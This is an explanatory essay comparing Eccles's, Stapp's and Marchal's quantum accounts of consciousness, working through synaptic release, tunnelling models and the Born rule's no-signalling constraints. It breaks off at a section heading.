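# Quantum accounts of consciousness: Eccles, Stapp and Marchal compared

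## What do the three proposals claim, and what physics do they use?

Quantum accounts of consciousness connect conscious experience with quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms, electrons and light. John Eccles (1903–1997) was a neurophysiologist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. He thought that the mind acts on the brain by changing the odds of tiny events in it. Henry Stapp, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, holds that the mind acts on the brain through quantum measurement. Bruno Marchal, of the University of Brussels, instead starts with minds, which he takes to be computations, and tries to derive physics from them.

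Eccles and Stapp both address the old problem of how a decision can move the body. When a woman decides to raise her arm and it goes up, a physiologist can trace the movement back from the muscle to a motor nerve and into the brain, finding an earlier physical cause at every stage. It is then hard to see what the decision contributed. This reasoning assumes what philosophers call the causal closure of the physical, the principle that physical laws and conditions settle the course of physical events, so we never need to refer to a thought or a feeling to explain them. Stapp (2006), in *Quantum Interactive Dualism*, traces the principle to classical physics, where the state of all particles and fields at one moment fixes their state at every later moment.

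Schwartz, Stapp and Beauregard (2005), in *Quantum physics in neuroscience and psychology*, hold that within classical physics a conscious experience could only be a by-product of brain activity with no effects of its own, or identical to some activity in the brain. They reject both options. If pleasure and pain had no effects, they argue, it would be a mystery why pleasure mostly accompanies what benefits an animal and pain what damages it. They argue against identity by comparing the mind with a wheel. The positions and motions of a wheel's parts entail that it is round, but no list of positions and motions in a brain entails that anything hurts. A defender of the identity theory can reply that people described lightning for centuries without mentioning electricity, even though lightning was an electrical discharge. The wheel argument therefore gives a reason to look for an alternative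 to the identity theory, but doesn't show that one is needed.

Eccles chose interactive dualism, the view that mind and matter are distinct and that each acts on the other. This view requires a place where physical causes do not fully determine what happens. Eccles (1986), in *Do Mental Events Cause Neural Events Analogously to the Probability Fields*, reasoned that an immaterial intention could act only at the "most subtle and plastic level" of brain events. Marchal starts from computationalism, the view that a mind is a computation, so that a correct digital replacement for the brain would preserve experience. Computationalism does not require physical causes to leave anything undetermined. It is close to the ordinary scientific opinion, which Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, describe as the assumption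 that consciousness arises from complex computations among neurons.

Quantum theory predicts only the odds of a single event, but that alone does not give intentions a role in causing actions. A believer in causal closure can retreat to a weaker version, in which physical conditions fix the odds and chance determines the outcome. Chance is also not much like a decision, because an arm that goes up at random is not an arm that somebody raised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004), randomness is a problem for goal-directed volition, and statistical laws constrain large numbers of quantum events even where each single event is open. An intention must therefore either change the odds themselves, as Eccles proposed, or enter at some point that quantum theory leaves unspecified, as Stapp proposed.

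### A measurement with two results

The simplest quantum measurement has two possible results. The philosopher Alin Cucu, in *Does Consciousness-Collapse Quantum Mechanics Facilitate Dualistic Mental Causation?*, uses such a case, the spin of an electron, to explain what dualists hope to gain from quantum theory. Spin behaves in some respects like a tiny compass needle, except that anyone who measures it along a vertical axis finds it pointing up or down and never anywhere between. Before the measurement, physicists describe the electron by a quantum state, the mathematical object from which they compute the probabilities of the results:

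ψ = a (up) + b (down)

If neither a nor b is zero, the state is a superposition, a combination of both alternatives. The numbers a and b are amplitudes. Unlike probabilities, they can be negative or even complex, so two contributions to the same result can cancel each other, an effect called interference. The Born rule converts amplitudes to probabilities. The probability of "up" is |a|², the probability of "down" is |b|², and the two add up to 1. In *The Quantum-Classical and Mind-Brain Linkages* (2007), Stapp applies the same rule to a whole brain, so the chance of finding the brain in an "expected" state is the squared absolute value of the overlap between that state and the actual one.

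Between measurements the state changes smoothly and without randomness. Suppose the electron starts out pointing up and a magnetic field slowly tips it to the right. When the field has turned it through an angle θ, a is cos(θ/2) and b is sin(θ/2). The probability of "up" is three quarters at 60 degrees and one half at 90 degrees. The Schrödinger equation, the basic law of motion in quantum theory, fixes these numbers in advance for every moment.

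If somebody then measures and gets "up", measuring again at once will give "up" again. The old state, with its even odds, no longer gives the right predictions, so the physicist must replace it with the state "up" alone. This jump to one result is called the collapse of the quantum state. Physicists disagree about whether collapse really happens. On the many-worlds interpretation it never does, because both results occur, each in its own branch of reality. Some physicists have also held that collapse requires a conscious observer.

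A superposition is different from a mixture, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a mixture is a large batch of electrons, half pointing up and half pointing down, in random order. An experimenter who measures one along the vertical axis gets "up" half the time, as with the superposition in which a and b are equal. The difference appears when the experimenter turns the apparatus on its side and measures left against right. The electrons in the equal superposition all give "right", because the magnetic field had turned them that way, while those from the mixture give "right" only half the time.

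An experimenter therefore cannot tell from even odds on one measurement which of the two cases applies. Gassab and colleagues make this point about a packet of energy in a microtubule, one of the protein tubes inside a cell. The packet may have a good chance of turning up at either of two sites without being in a quantum superposition of both. Likewise, an event that happens in a neuron half the time is not by itself evidence of a superposition.

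Decoherence is the loss of observable interference between alternatives when a system interacts with its surroundings. Air molecules, light or water carry away information about whether the electron was up or down, and after that no measurement on the electron alone can distinguish its state from a mixture of the two. Brains are warm and wet, and Schwartz and colleagues accept that decoherence in them is strong, though how fast it acts there is a separate question. Decoherence does not pick a result. If up and down were equally likely before, they still are, and any view that includes collapse needs something further to explain the single result that people see.

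### Questions and answers

The mathematician John von Neumann, who gave quantum theory a rigorous form, separated the smooth evolution from what happens at a measurement. Stapp splits the measurement in two, which gives three processes. Process 1 is the choice of a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the spin up?", and of when to ask it. Process 2 is the smooth evolution between measurements. Process 3 is nature's answer, which follows the Born rule. Stapp compares this to the game of twenty questions, in which one player can ask anything but cannot control the answers.

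The useful thing about this division is that asking a question already changes the state, before any answer arrives. Schwartz and colleagues write the state as a matrix, S, and use an operator, P, that strips away everything in S except the part belonging to "yes". With I as the operator that leaves everything alone, I − P keeps the part belonging to "no". Process 1 is then the change

S → PSP + (I − P)S(I − P)

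For the electron that points right, S is a two-by-two matrix in which every entry is ½. The two diagonal entries are the probabilities of "up" and "down", and the other two describe the interference. Asking "Up?" leaves the diagonal unchanged and sets the other two entries to zero, which turns the superposition into a mixture. The probability of "yes" is the trace of PSP (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by the trace of S, which is ½, as the Born rule requires.

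Now suppose someone asks "Right?" instead. The answer is certain to be "yes", and S doesn't change. But if someone asks "Up?" first, the answer to a later "Right?" is "yes" only half the time. So the choice of question affects what happens afterwards, without any change in the Born rule.

Physicists don't dispute any of this when the question is how to set a magnet in a laboratory. Stapp applies it to the brain. In his view, a conscious agent puts questions to its own brain, and no known law determines which questions it asks or when. He calls these choices "free" in that sense. This is a weak sense of the word, because something can have a physical cause even if a theory has no law for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the use of mental states to complete the account of measurement as highly speculative.

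### The synapse

Eccles and Stapp both illustrate their proposals with the chemical synapse. A nerve impulse, a brief electrical pulse, travels along one neuron's fibre to a terminal that lies very close to the next neuron. Its arrival opens channels in the terminal's membrane, and calcium ions flow in. The terminal contains small sacs called vesicles. Eccles's *The Effect of Silent Thinking on the Cerebral Cortex* gives the contents of each as 5,000 to 10,000 molecules of a transmitter substance. The calcium can trigger a vesicle to release its contents into the gap between the neurons, a process called exocytosis. The transmitter then binds to receptors on the second neuron and makes that neuron more or less likely to fire. Often, though, no vesicle opens. Eccles puts the chance of a release at a single terminal at 0.5 or less per impulse. A pyramidal cell, the large type of neuron he had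 in mind, has around 10,000 of these synapses, so its firing depends on a great many of these small events.

Schwartz and colleagues argue that "released" and "not released" are alternatives in a quantum state, like "up" and "down". A calcium channel is less than a nanometre wide at its narrowest, and by the uncertainty principle a particle confined so tightly must have a wide spread of sideways velocities. The ion's quantum state therefore spreads out on the way to the vesicle, and part of it hits the trigger site while part of it misses. This may well be correct, but the unreliability of synapses does not prove it. Heat alone makes molecules move at random, and a biologist can model the trigger for exocytosis statistically with thermodynamics as well as with quantum mechanics.

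### Where the odds come in

Eccles proposed that an intention changes the probability of exocytosis. For example, a terminal that would release transmitter on 30 of every 100 impulses might release it on 35 while its owner concentrates on moving a finger. In his account, the mind changes this probability at thousands of synapses together, but only at synapses that impulses are already reaching, and it does not fire neurons by itself. Eccles borrowed the idea from the physicist Henry Margenau, who had suggested that the mind resembles a probability field, which carries neither matter nor energy.

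In Stapp's terms, Eccles has the mind interfere with Process 3. But the Born rule already determines the probability of release, given the synapse's quantum state. If the intention changes that probability without changing the state, the Born rule is false in brains. If it changes the state, it acts as a physical force does, and the comparison with a field that carries no energy needs much more explanation.

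Stapp's proposal leaves the quantum probabilities unchanged. The agent chooses which question to put to the brain and how often, and the answers are random, with probabilities given by the Born rule. Stapp concedes that this might achieve nothing, since the random answers tend to cancel out the effect of the questions on average. He therefore relies on the quantum Zeno effect, in which measuring a system repeatedly in quick succession slows its change. He supposes that mental effort speeds up the questions and so holds a chosen pattern of brain activity in place. Stapp went further in a 2015 proposal, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, in which the values in observers' minds also bias the answers. This brings him much closer to Eccles.

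Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, asks what a person could predict if computationalism were true. He imagines a machine that scans and destroys a traveller in Brussels, then rebuilds the traveller from the scan in both Washington and Moscow. An onlooker can predict everything that will happen, but each copy will find itself in only one city, and before the scan the traveller cannot tell which it will be. Marchal thinks it reasonable to give each city a probability of ½. He calls this inability to predict first-person indeterminacy, and he argues that physical probabilities in general arise in the same way, from the many computations that could continue a person's present state. He is not trying to explain how intentions could act on the brain, and he gives quantum events no causal role in thought. His argument would work equally well if every synapse were deterministic.

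For Eccles and Stapp, the Born rule is a law that the mind either alters or works around, while Marchal has to explain why there should be such a rule at all. The traveller's even odds do not explain it, because they involve no amplitudes that could cancel. As they stand, they resemble the shuffled batch of electrons more than the superposition.

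## How could an intention change the odds at a synapse?

Eccles defended dualism for years before he had a mechanism for it. In *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), he and the philosopher Karl Popper divided reality into three worlds. World 1 is matter and energy, World 2 is subjective experience, and World 3 is the products of thought, such as theories and stories. Eccles had to find where World 2 acts on World 1. According to Closer to Truth's *Popper and Eccles' Interactionist Dualism*, he argued for a neurophysiological interface through which a "self-conscious mind" selects, interprets and unifies brain activity.

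This gave physiologists a region to study but no specific event to look for. As late as 1982, Eccles wrote only that the mind acts on "an extremely complex dynamic system of interacting neurons". In his later lecture on silent thinking, he listed that statement among the "nebular" hypotheses, along with those of several colleagues, and proposed instead that the mind acts at one kind of site, the spot in a nerve terminal where a vesicle opens.

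The lecture's evidence that thoughts affect the brain came from Per Roland's studies of blood flow. Roland's group injected radioactive xenon into an artery and used 254 detectors over one side of the head to find where blood flow rose over about the next 45 seconds. When people waited for a faint touch on a finger, flow rose in the finger area of the sensory cortex, although no touch came. When people mentally rehearsed a sequence of finger movements without moving, flow rose only in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. Silently counting down from 50 in threes raised flow by 20 and 15 per cent in the angular gyrus, which people need for arithmetic.

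These results don't count against the identity theory, although Eccles thought they did. An identity theorist thinks that waiting for a touch is an activity of the brain, and so expects extra blood flow somewhere during the wait. The method also averages over 45 seconds, so it can't show whether the thought came before the first change in the neurons. The results left Eccles with the difficult task of explaining how the opening of single vesicles could lead to the activation of whole regions of cortex.

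### The probability field and the vesicular grid

Eccles took the idea he needed from Margenau, who wrote in a 1984 book that the mind is a nonmaterial field and that "its closest analogue is perhaps a probability field". Margenau also argued that the mind need not supply any energy, because a brain is always poised between several possible changes, and if one requires more energy than another, the organism supplies the difference.

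Up to this point, Eccles's proposal rests entirely on an analogy between the mental field and a quantum probability field. The probabilities for an electron's spin follow from its quantum state and are not a separate object that pushes the spin up or down. A probability field lacks energy in much the way that the odds in a card game lack weight, and this doesn't show that some other thing without energy could alter the odds. Eccles gave no equation for the mental field, no rule for its strength at a given synapse and no account of how an intention to move a finger produces it.

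The mechanism begins once the release probability has changed, and it depends on the anatomy of the terminal. Electron microscopists had found that vesicles sit in a regular pattern against the inner face of the terminal's membrane. Eccles called this pattern the presynaptic vesicular grid and estimated that each grid holds about 50 vesicles. The terminal holds thousands more, but only those in the grid are in position to open. An impulse opens at most one of them, and often none.

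Eccles took the limit of one vesicle per impulse as evidence that the grid has a subtle organisation of its own and acts as a unit. If each of 50 vesicles opened independently, and the chance of at least one opening was 30 per cent, two or more would open together on about 5 of every 100 impulses. If that never happens, something must coordinate them. On his account, each impulse therefore presents the mind with a single yes-or-no event that has a probability well below 1.

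### Is a vesicle small enough?

A vesicle is enormous by the standards of quantum physics, and Eccles saw that it might be too heavy for quantum uncertainty to matter. He tested this with the uncertainty principle. For an object of mass m, the principle relates the spread in position, Δx, to the spread in velocity, Δv:

Δx × Δv ≥ ħ / 2m

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A vesicle 40 nanometres across has a mass of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ kg. If its position is uncertain by 1 nanometre, its velocity must be uncertain by at least about 2 micrometres per second.

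Heat also makes the vesicle move randomly, because water molecules strike it from all sides. Its typical thermal speed along any one direction is √(kT/m), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and m the vesicle's mass. At body temperature this is about 0.4 metres per second, roughly 200,000 times the quantum figure. The vesicle doesn't get far at that speed before further collisions turn it round, but heat is still clearly the larger source of randomness.

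Eccles argued that because the vesicle is already in position, only a small patch of membrane has to move, not the whole vesicle. He took the patch to measure about 10 nanometres in each dimension, with a mass of 10⁻²¹ kg. For an uncertainty of 1 nanometre in its position, he calculated a velocity of 10 nanometres in a tenth of a millisecond, which is about how fast a vesicle opens. He concluded that a mental intention could conceivably modify the release.

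Eccles's arithmetic is correct, apart from a factor of two that makes no difference. But he compared the quantum speed with the speed of exocytosis when he should have compared it with the patch's thermal speed, which is about 2 metres per second, roughly 20,000 times the value he calculated. So quantum uncertainty in the patch's own motion contributes almost nothing to whether it moves on a given impulse.

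A defender might answer that thermal motion is itself quantum, because each molecular collision magnifies the small uncertainties left by the one before. This may be true, and it would make release undetermined after all. But an intention would then have to act on the surrounding water instead of the grid, steering the collisions of a vast number of molecules. According to Smith (2008), in *Synapses, Quantum Theory and Panpsychism*, Eccles quickly realised that thermal agitation would swamp any direct quantum effect on a vesicle. To act through quantum uncertainty, the mind would need something much lighter to act on.

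### Psychons, dendrons and large numbers

In a 1990 paper, Eccles divided the cortex into units called dendrons. Each is a bundle of dendrites, the branching fibres on which pyramidal cells receive signals, together with the synapses on them. He assigned each dendron a psychon, an elementary unit of experience. He proposed that a psychon acts on its own dendron by raising the probability that the dendron's active synapses release neurotransmitter.

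The pairing explained which synapses an intention reaches, something the 1986 paper had left vague. It also gave each psychon the many synapses that Eccles needed. Suppose impulses arrive at 1,000 of a pyramidal cell's synapses within a short interval, and each synapse has a 30 per cent chance of releasing transmitter. On average 300 will do so, with a typical chance variation of about 14 in either direction. If an intention raises each probability to 35 per cent, the average rises to 350, an increase more than three times the usual chance variation. At a single synapse, the same change would add only one release in every twenty impulses, which is too few to control the movement of an arm.

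Eccles relied on further amplification. Many pyramidal cells would receive the same mental influence together, and the cells it excited would then excite their neighbours. The amplification is ordinary physiology, since a consistent change at enough synapses could cause a large change in firing.

Karl Pribram, a neuroscientist who knew Eccles, noted in a piece for the Pari Center that Eccles defined the dendrons clearly but left the psychons undefined. The theory doesn't specify how many psychons make up the wish to raise an arm, how they combine into one experience, or what ties a psychon to one bundle of fibres rather than another. Anatomists can look for dendrons, but finding them would provide no evidence about whether psychons exist.

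### A lighter trigger

The German physicist Friedrich Beck supplied the lighter object. In 1992 he and Eccles published a model in which a vesicle's release depends on quantum tunnelling, where a particle passes through an energy barrier that it lacks the energy to climb over. Eccles kept the model, alongside the psychons, in his last book on the subject, *How the Self Controls Its Brain* (1994).

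In the model, a nerve impulse reaching the terminal lifts part of the grid into a metastable state, which can persist for a while although a lower-energy state is available. A barrier separates this state from the one that leads to exocytosis. Beck and Eccles described the crossing in terms of a quasi-particle, a collective motion of many particles that behaves mathematically like a single particle with its own mass. After the impulse, the quasi-particle's quantum state combines two alternatives, one on each side of the barrier. When the state collapses, the quasi-particle ends up on one side, and if that is the far side, the vesicle opens.

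How likely this is depends very strongly on mass. For a flat barrier of width d, the chance of getting through at one attempt is roughly

exp(−2d √(2M(V − E)) / ħ)

where M is the particle's mass and V − E is the amount by which the barrier exceeds its energy. Take a barrier 1 nanometre wide that stands 0.01 electronvolts above the particle's energy. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt.) An electron gets through on about 36 per cent of attempts and a particle ten times as heavy on about 4 per cent. For a hydrogen atom the chance is about one in 10¹⁹.

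Beck and Eccles also had to show that heat wouldn't carry the quasi-particle over the barrier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their conditions are that the energy must exceed about 10⁻² electronvolts for quantum processes to stand out from thermal ones at room temperature, and that the effective mass must be less than about 10 electron masses over distances of several nanometres. But *Understanding Physical Processes in Describing a State of Consciousness* (2023) puts the mass limit at 6 hydrogen masses, about a thousand times larger.

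A rough estimate shows that both limits can be right. A particle confined to a distance d has a momentum of about h/d, where h is Planck's constant, and so a kinetic energy of about h²/(2Md²). Heat gives it about kT/2, which at room temperature is 0.013 electronvolts. Setting the two equal gives the largest distance over which the quantum motion is still the greater:

d = h / √(MkT)

| Object | Mass (kg) | Largest distance (nm) |
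|---|---|---|
| Vesicle | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00006 |
| Eccles's patch of membrane | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0003 |
| Six hydrogen atoms | 10⁻²⁶ | 0.1 |
| Ten electrons | 9 × 10⁻³⁰ | 3.4 |

So the limit of 6 hydrogen masses applies to a barrier about as wide as an atom, and the limit of 10 electron masses to one several nanometres wide. This estimate is more favourable to quantum effects than the minimum from the uncertainty principle, yet the vesicle and the patch are still far too heavy to meet it, while a light enough quasi-particle does. If such a quasi-particle exists in the grid, the 1992 model repairs the defect in the 1986 argument as far as heat is concerned.

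The same energies set how long the quantum process takes. Planck's constant divided by 10⁻² electronvolts is about 4 × 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is consistent with the upper limit of about 10⁻¹² seconds that Beck and Eccles gave. Cellular processes take 10⁻⁹ seconds or longer, so the surroundings hardly move during the tunnelling. Physicists can therefore treat the barrier as fixed and calculate the tunnelling separately from everything else in the cell.

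With suitable values for the barrier, the model can give any release probability between 0 and 0.7. Eccles put the probability at real synapses at 0.5 or less, so the model could hardly have disagreed with observation. A narrower prediction based on a measured barrier would have tested it.

Beck and Eccles bring the mind into their account only through the further claim that volition "becomes neurally effective by momentarily increasing the probability of exocytosis". They did not derive this claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also observes. A derivation would have to show how an intention changes something in the tunnelling formula, because otherwise the probability stays the same. In the example with a particle of ten electron masses, going from 30 releases per hundred impulses to 35 requires lowering the barrier by about a tenth, or roughly 0.001 electronvolts. An electric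 field could lower it by that much.

### Electrons and solitons

Beck later proposed a specific trigger, the transfer of an electron in the synaptic membrane. *Quantum Processes in the Brain* (Beck and Eccles, 1998), published after Eccles's death, proposes that the electron's move changes the shape of the membrane, which starts the release of neurotransmitter. An electron is light enough for quantum effects to matter, and chemists already had a theory, developed by Rudolph Marcus and Joshua Jortner, for calculating how fast electrons pass between biological molecules.

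The choice makes a quantum trigger harder to distinguish from a thermal one. The simplest test would be to cool the synapse, because tunnelling through a fixed barrier hardly depends on temperature, whereas jumping over it does. In Marcus's theory, however, the electron can tunnel only after thermal motion has shifted the molecules around it so that it would have the same energy in either place. Cooling would therefore slow either kind of trigger, so this test cannot tell them apart.

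Beck and Eccles also seem to have wanted different things from the model. Their 1998 paper says that conscious action is "essentially related to quantum state reduction" (collapse). But Beck, writing alone in 2001, said that science "cannot, by its very nature, present any answer" to questions about the mind. On that view, the tunnelling model is biophysics, and the claim about intentions is a philosophical addition that the model doesn't support or depend on.

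Danko Georgiev, a physician turned theorist, has tried to update the trigger with molecular biology. In an early version, set out in *The Causal Consciousness*, quantum processes in microtubules tune a protein called beta-neurexin, whose vibrations would help to detach the calcium sensor from the release machinery. A simpler, later version, in Georgiev and Glazebrook's *The quantum physics of synaptic communication via the SNARE protein complex* (2018), identifies the quasi-particle with a Davydov soliton, a packet of vibrational energy that travels along a coiled protein together with the distortion it causes.

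The coiled proteins are the SNAREs. Some sit on the vesicle and others on the terminal's membrane. They wind round one another, closing like a zip, and pull the membranes together until they fuse. Georgiev and Glazebrook suggest that the soliton twists the coils and so drives the zipping. This improves on the 1992 proposal in one respect, since biologists know that the SNAREs exist and that they drive fusion.

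The soliton's mass is more of a problem. In *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind-brain problem*, Georgiev (2020) puts it at about 5 per cent of a proton's mass and says that the soliton tunnels readily. That mass is about 92 electron masses, nine times the limit that Beck and Eccles set for distances of several nanometres. By the rough estimate above, the soliton's quantum motion would exceed its thermal motion only over distances below about 1.1 nanometres. Whether it qualifies as the quantum trigger therefore depends on how wide the barrier is. It must also survive at body temperature long enough to reach that barrier.

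Other researchers have proposed a role for tunnelling for reasons unrelated to dualism. *Quantum Tunneling–Gated Vesicle Fusion*, a 2025 preprint, proposes that release begins with the linked transfer of a proton and an electron, to explain why some vesicles open very quickly after calcium enters while others take much longer. *Quantum biology*, a recent review, also states that tunnelling can affect transmitter release. Even if these proposals are right, they don't support Eccles, because electrons and protons tunnel in many chemical reactions at rates set by physical conditions, and nobody thinks those reactions depend on an intention.

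### What calcium already explains

Physiologists have learned much more about transmitter release since 1992, mostly about the role of calcium. Smith describes the sequence. When an impulse opens the channels in the terminal, calcium enters a space about 200 nanometres across around a vesicle. Its concentration there rises to between 10 and 25 micromolar for about 300 microseconds. The ions bind to synaptotagmin, the calcium sensor protein. Each synaptotagmin molecule binds four or five ions, and a vesicle carries about fifteen of the molecules. Together with the SNAREs and other proteins, they open a pore 1 to 2 nanometres wide, and the transmitter escapes through it.

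Smith puts the number of calcium ions in that small space at 25 billion or more, but this must be a slip. At the concentrations he gives, a sphere 200 nanometres across contains between 25 and 63 free ions. A number that small typically varies at random by 13 to 20 per cent, so the vesicle can be exposed to noticeably different amounts of calcium from one moment to the next even if the impulses are identical.

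The chance of release is very sensitive to such differences. *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy efficient synapses* (2023), which models how reliably synapses transmit, relates the two with a Hill equation, a standard formula for processes in which several molecules must bind:

p = cⁿ / (Kⁿ + cⁿ)

Here p is the release probability, c is the calcium concentration, K is the concentration at which p reaches one half, and n measures how steeply p rises with c. Experiments suggest that n is 3 or 4. If n is 4, an increase of only 6 per cent in calcium raises p from 0.30 to 0.35.

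An experimenter who saw release rise by that much while somebody concentrated on moving a finger would first have to rule out a 6 per cent change in calcium, which the brain can produce in ordinary ways. For example, other neurons can adjust the calcium channels chemically through G-proteins. To detect the effect Eccles had in mind, the experimenter would have to hold the calcium, the chemistry and the incoming impulses constant, vary only the intention, and find that the odds of release still changed.

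Heat also seems able to open vesicles fast enough without tunnelling. In simulations that fit recordings from the calyx of Held, a giant synapse in the brainstem, three synaptotagmin molecules provide most of the reduction in the energy barrier to fusion. Each lowers the barrier by about 5kT, which speeds up thermal crossings about 150 times. Together, the three speed them up about three million times, enough for release within a millisecond.

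Smith concludes that it is difficult to see where quantum fluctuations could significantly affect this biochemistry. Complexity alone doesn't establish that, since a process with many steps could easily include a tunnelling step. But that step would also have to determine whether the vesicle opens. If calcium usually determines this, a change in the odds of tunnelling makes little difference to the odds of release.

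Eccles's description of the grid has held up in part. A lecture from HSTalks shows a triangular, grid-like protein network at a central synapse, much as he described, though its shape varies greatly with the type of synapse. His limit of one vesicle per impulse seems less general. The model in *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy efficient synapses* allows a connection between two neurons to release several vesicles at once. Such a connection can have more than one release site, so each grid may still release at most one vesicle per impulse, but a theory of intention has to allow for more than one yes-or-no event per connection.

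Eccles predicted that if the mind can act only at synapses that impulses are already reaching, it should lose all influence when background firing stops. He cited patients who lose consciousness because damage to the midbrain has shut off the system that keeps the cortex active. The prediction is correct, but anyone who thinks that consciousness is brain activity would make it too.

### Getting the synapses to agree

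The physicist Klaus Hepp objected in 1999 that even if a quantum trigger decided each release, this wouldn't produce a thought or an action. A mental state is accompanied by the coordinated firing of thousands of neurons. If the quantum events at different synapses are independent, the most plausible result is a noisy network.

In the earlier example, the size of the effect depends on the intention shifting all the synapses in the same direction. Raising the probability of release by five percentage points at all 1,000 synapses added 50 releases. If the intention instead raised the probability at randomly chosen synapses and lowered it by the same amount at the rest, the typical net change would be between one and two releases, far too few to notice against a chance variation of 14.

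Eccles thought the agreement came from the mind. He wrote that the field of an intention spreads over all the synapses of a neuron and over many other neurons with similar functions. This answers Hepp in a sense, because the synapses are no longer independent, but it assumes the order that needed explaining. The mind would also have to choose among synapses, because some excite the next cell and others inhibit it, so the effects of raising the odds everywhere could cancel out. Smith asks how the will selects the right ones, given that some pathways lead to the voice and others to the limbs. A person who decides to wave knows nothing about any of this, and Margenau had said that the mental field need not even have a definite position in space.

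Eccles proposed that each psychon belongs to one dendron, so it doesn't have to search for its target. But waving a hand requires many dendrons to act in the right order, and the pattern changes as people learn new skills. Something would have to keep the psychons matched to the brain's changing wiring. If the brain does that, it is already doing most of the coordination that Eccles assigned to the mind.

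In 2001, Beck suggested quantum stochastic resonance as an answer to this problem. In ordinary stochastic resonance, random noise helps a system respond to a weak, regular signal. For example, a switch that needs a push of ten units will never move if it receives a rhythmic push that peaks at eight. With a moderate amount of noise, it moves fairly often, mostly at the peaks of the rhythm, when it is closest to the threshold. In the quantum version, tunnelling helps the system cross the threshold. This could allow many unreliable synapses to follow a common rhythm.

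Stochastic resonance can reconcile randomness at single synapses with order in an assembly of them, but it doesn't explain where the order comes from, because it only amplifies a signal that all the synapses already receive. If that signal is a rhythm in the brain's electrical activity, the intention adds nothing. If it comes from the mind, its origin is still unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as unsolved.

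The physicist Matthew Fisher has since proposed another way to link the synapses, in which calcium phosphate clusters called Posner molecules carry entangled nuclear spins into different neurons. Entangled particles give results that match more closely than independent states would allow, so releases in distant neurons could become correlated without any signal between them. This would answer Hepp's point about independence, but it would not give Eccles what he wanted, because entanglement correlates results without letting anyone choose them.

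## Would shifting quantum odds break the laws of physics?

Quantum theory does not fix the result of a single measurement, but it does fix how often each result occurs over many measurements. Interactive dualists who appeal to quantum theory often confuse the two. For an electron in an equal superposition of up and down, the Born rule gives each result a probability of ½. In 10,000 measurements, a physicist therefore expects about 5,000 "up" results, with a typical chance variation of 50. A mind that produced 6,000 would make the Born rule false for those electrons, which is breaking a law of quantum theory rather than using a gap in it.

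Cucu applies this to actions in *Does Consciousness-Collapse Quantum Mechanics Facilitate Dualistic Mental Causation?* If the Born rule gives each of four brain states a probability of ¼, an action that depends on one of them can't follow 40 per cent of the decisions to perform it. A dualist could suppose that many different brain states produce the same action, which would make success more likely, but a person who decided to raise an arm would still sometimes stamp a foot instead. Cucu concludes that dualists must either keep the Born rule and give up free choice in the strong sense, or accept that the rule fails where minds act. Eccles's proposal requires the second option, because an intention that raises the rate of release from 30 to 35 per cent changes a frequency set by the rule.

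A subtler idea is that the mind leaves each synapse's release frequency alone and controls only the pattern of releases across synapses. Suppose two synapses each release transmitter on 30 of every 100 impulses, independently of each other. Both will release on about 9. If a mind made them always release together, each would keep its rate of 30 per cent, but the joint rate would rise from 9 to 30 per cent. This would also break the Born rule, because the rule gives probabilities for combinations of results too.

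### Messages through entangled pairs

Stapp objected that Eccles and Beck, by disturbing the quantum probabilities, would in principle allow causal anomalies such as messages sent backward in time. The argument uses entangled particles. Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart and share many pairs of electrons, one of each pair in each place, in the state

ψ = (1/√2)(up, up) + (1/√2)(down, down)

Whenever both measure along the vertical axis, they get the same result, and half the results are "up". Bob can't use this to send Alice a message, because he can't choose his result. He can choose what to measure, or put his electron in a magnetic field first, but neither changes how often she gets each result. *de Broglie's double solution program* (2017) gives the general reason, which is that the matrix from which one partner calculates the local probabilities is the same whatever the other partner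 does. Physicists call this the no-signalling condition, and its proof relies on the Born rule.

Suppose Bob can get "up" 60 per cent of the time by intending it. The two results still agree, so Alice's frequency also rises to 60 per cent. With 400 pairs, she expects 200 "up" results if Bob does nothing, with a standard deviation of 10. If he intends "up", she expects 240, which is four standard deviations higher. If she treats any count above 220 as a "yes", she will misread him only about 2 per cent of the time, and no light signal needs to pass between them.

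According to relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about the order of two events that are too far apart for light to travel between them in time. If Bob sends a message that arrives instantly by his clocks, it therefore arrives before he sent it by some other observer's clocks. If Alice is moving quickly away from Bob and can send a reply that is instant by her clocks, it can reach him before he sends his message.

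Experiments have given no good reason to think such influences exist. The psychologist Daryl Bem reported that volunteers found a hidden erotic picture 53.1 per cent of the time, although a computer chose its position only after they had guessed. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* describes three preregistered studies, in which the researchers fixed their predictions and analysis in advance. The first failed to reproduce Bem's result, and in the third volunteers were right on 50.07 per cent of 217,800 such trials, which is consistent with chance.

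A defender of biased odds could accept that they allow faster-than-light signals and change the account of time instead. *Gravity-induced wavefunction-collapse in a temporally expanding spacetime* (2017) takes this approach in an unorthodox theory of collapse. In its example, Bob removes an aperture from his apparatus, and the ratio between Alice's two results changes from 1:1 to 2:1. The paper denies that this conflicts with relativity, because in its theory causes and effects unfold in a direction of their own, outside ordinary spacetime. A dualist could argue similarly, but would then need a new theory of space and time to explain how the mind raises an arm.

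The size of the violation also matters. *Grover search and the no-signaling principle* (2015) considers a rule in which probabilities are proportional to |a|²⁺ᵟ instead of |a|². It proves that if n two-state particles can carry a signal with bias ε, then δ must be at least of the order of ε/n. A noticeable signal therefore requires a noticeable departure from the Born rule, and a tiny departure could do little harm. But Eccles needed a large one. Under this rule, moving a release probability from 30 to 35 per cent would require an exponent of about 1.46 instead of 2.

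### Could the bias exist only in brains?

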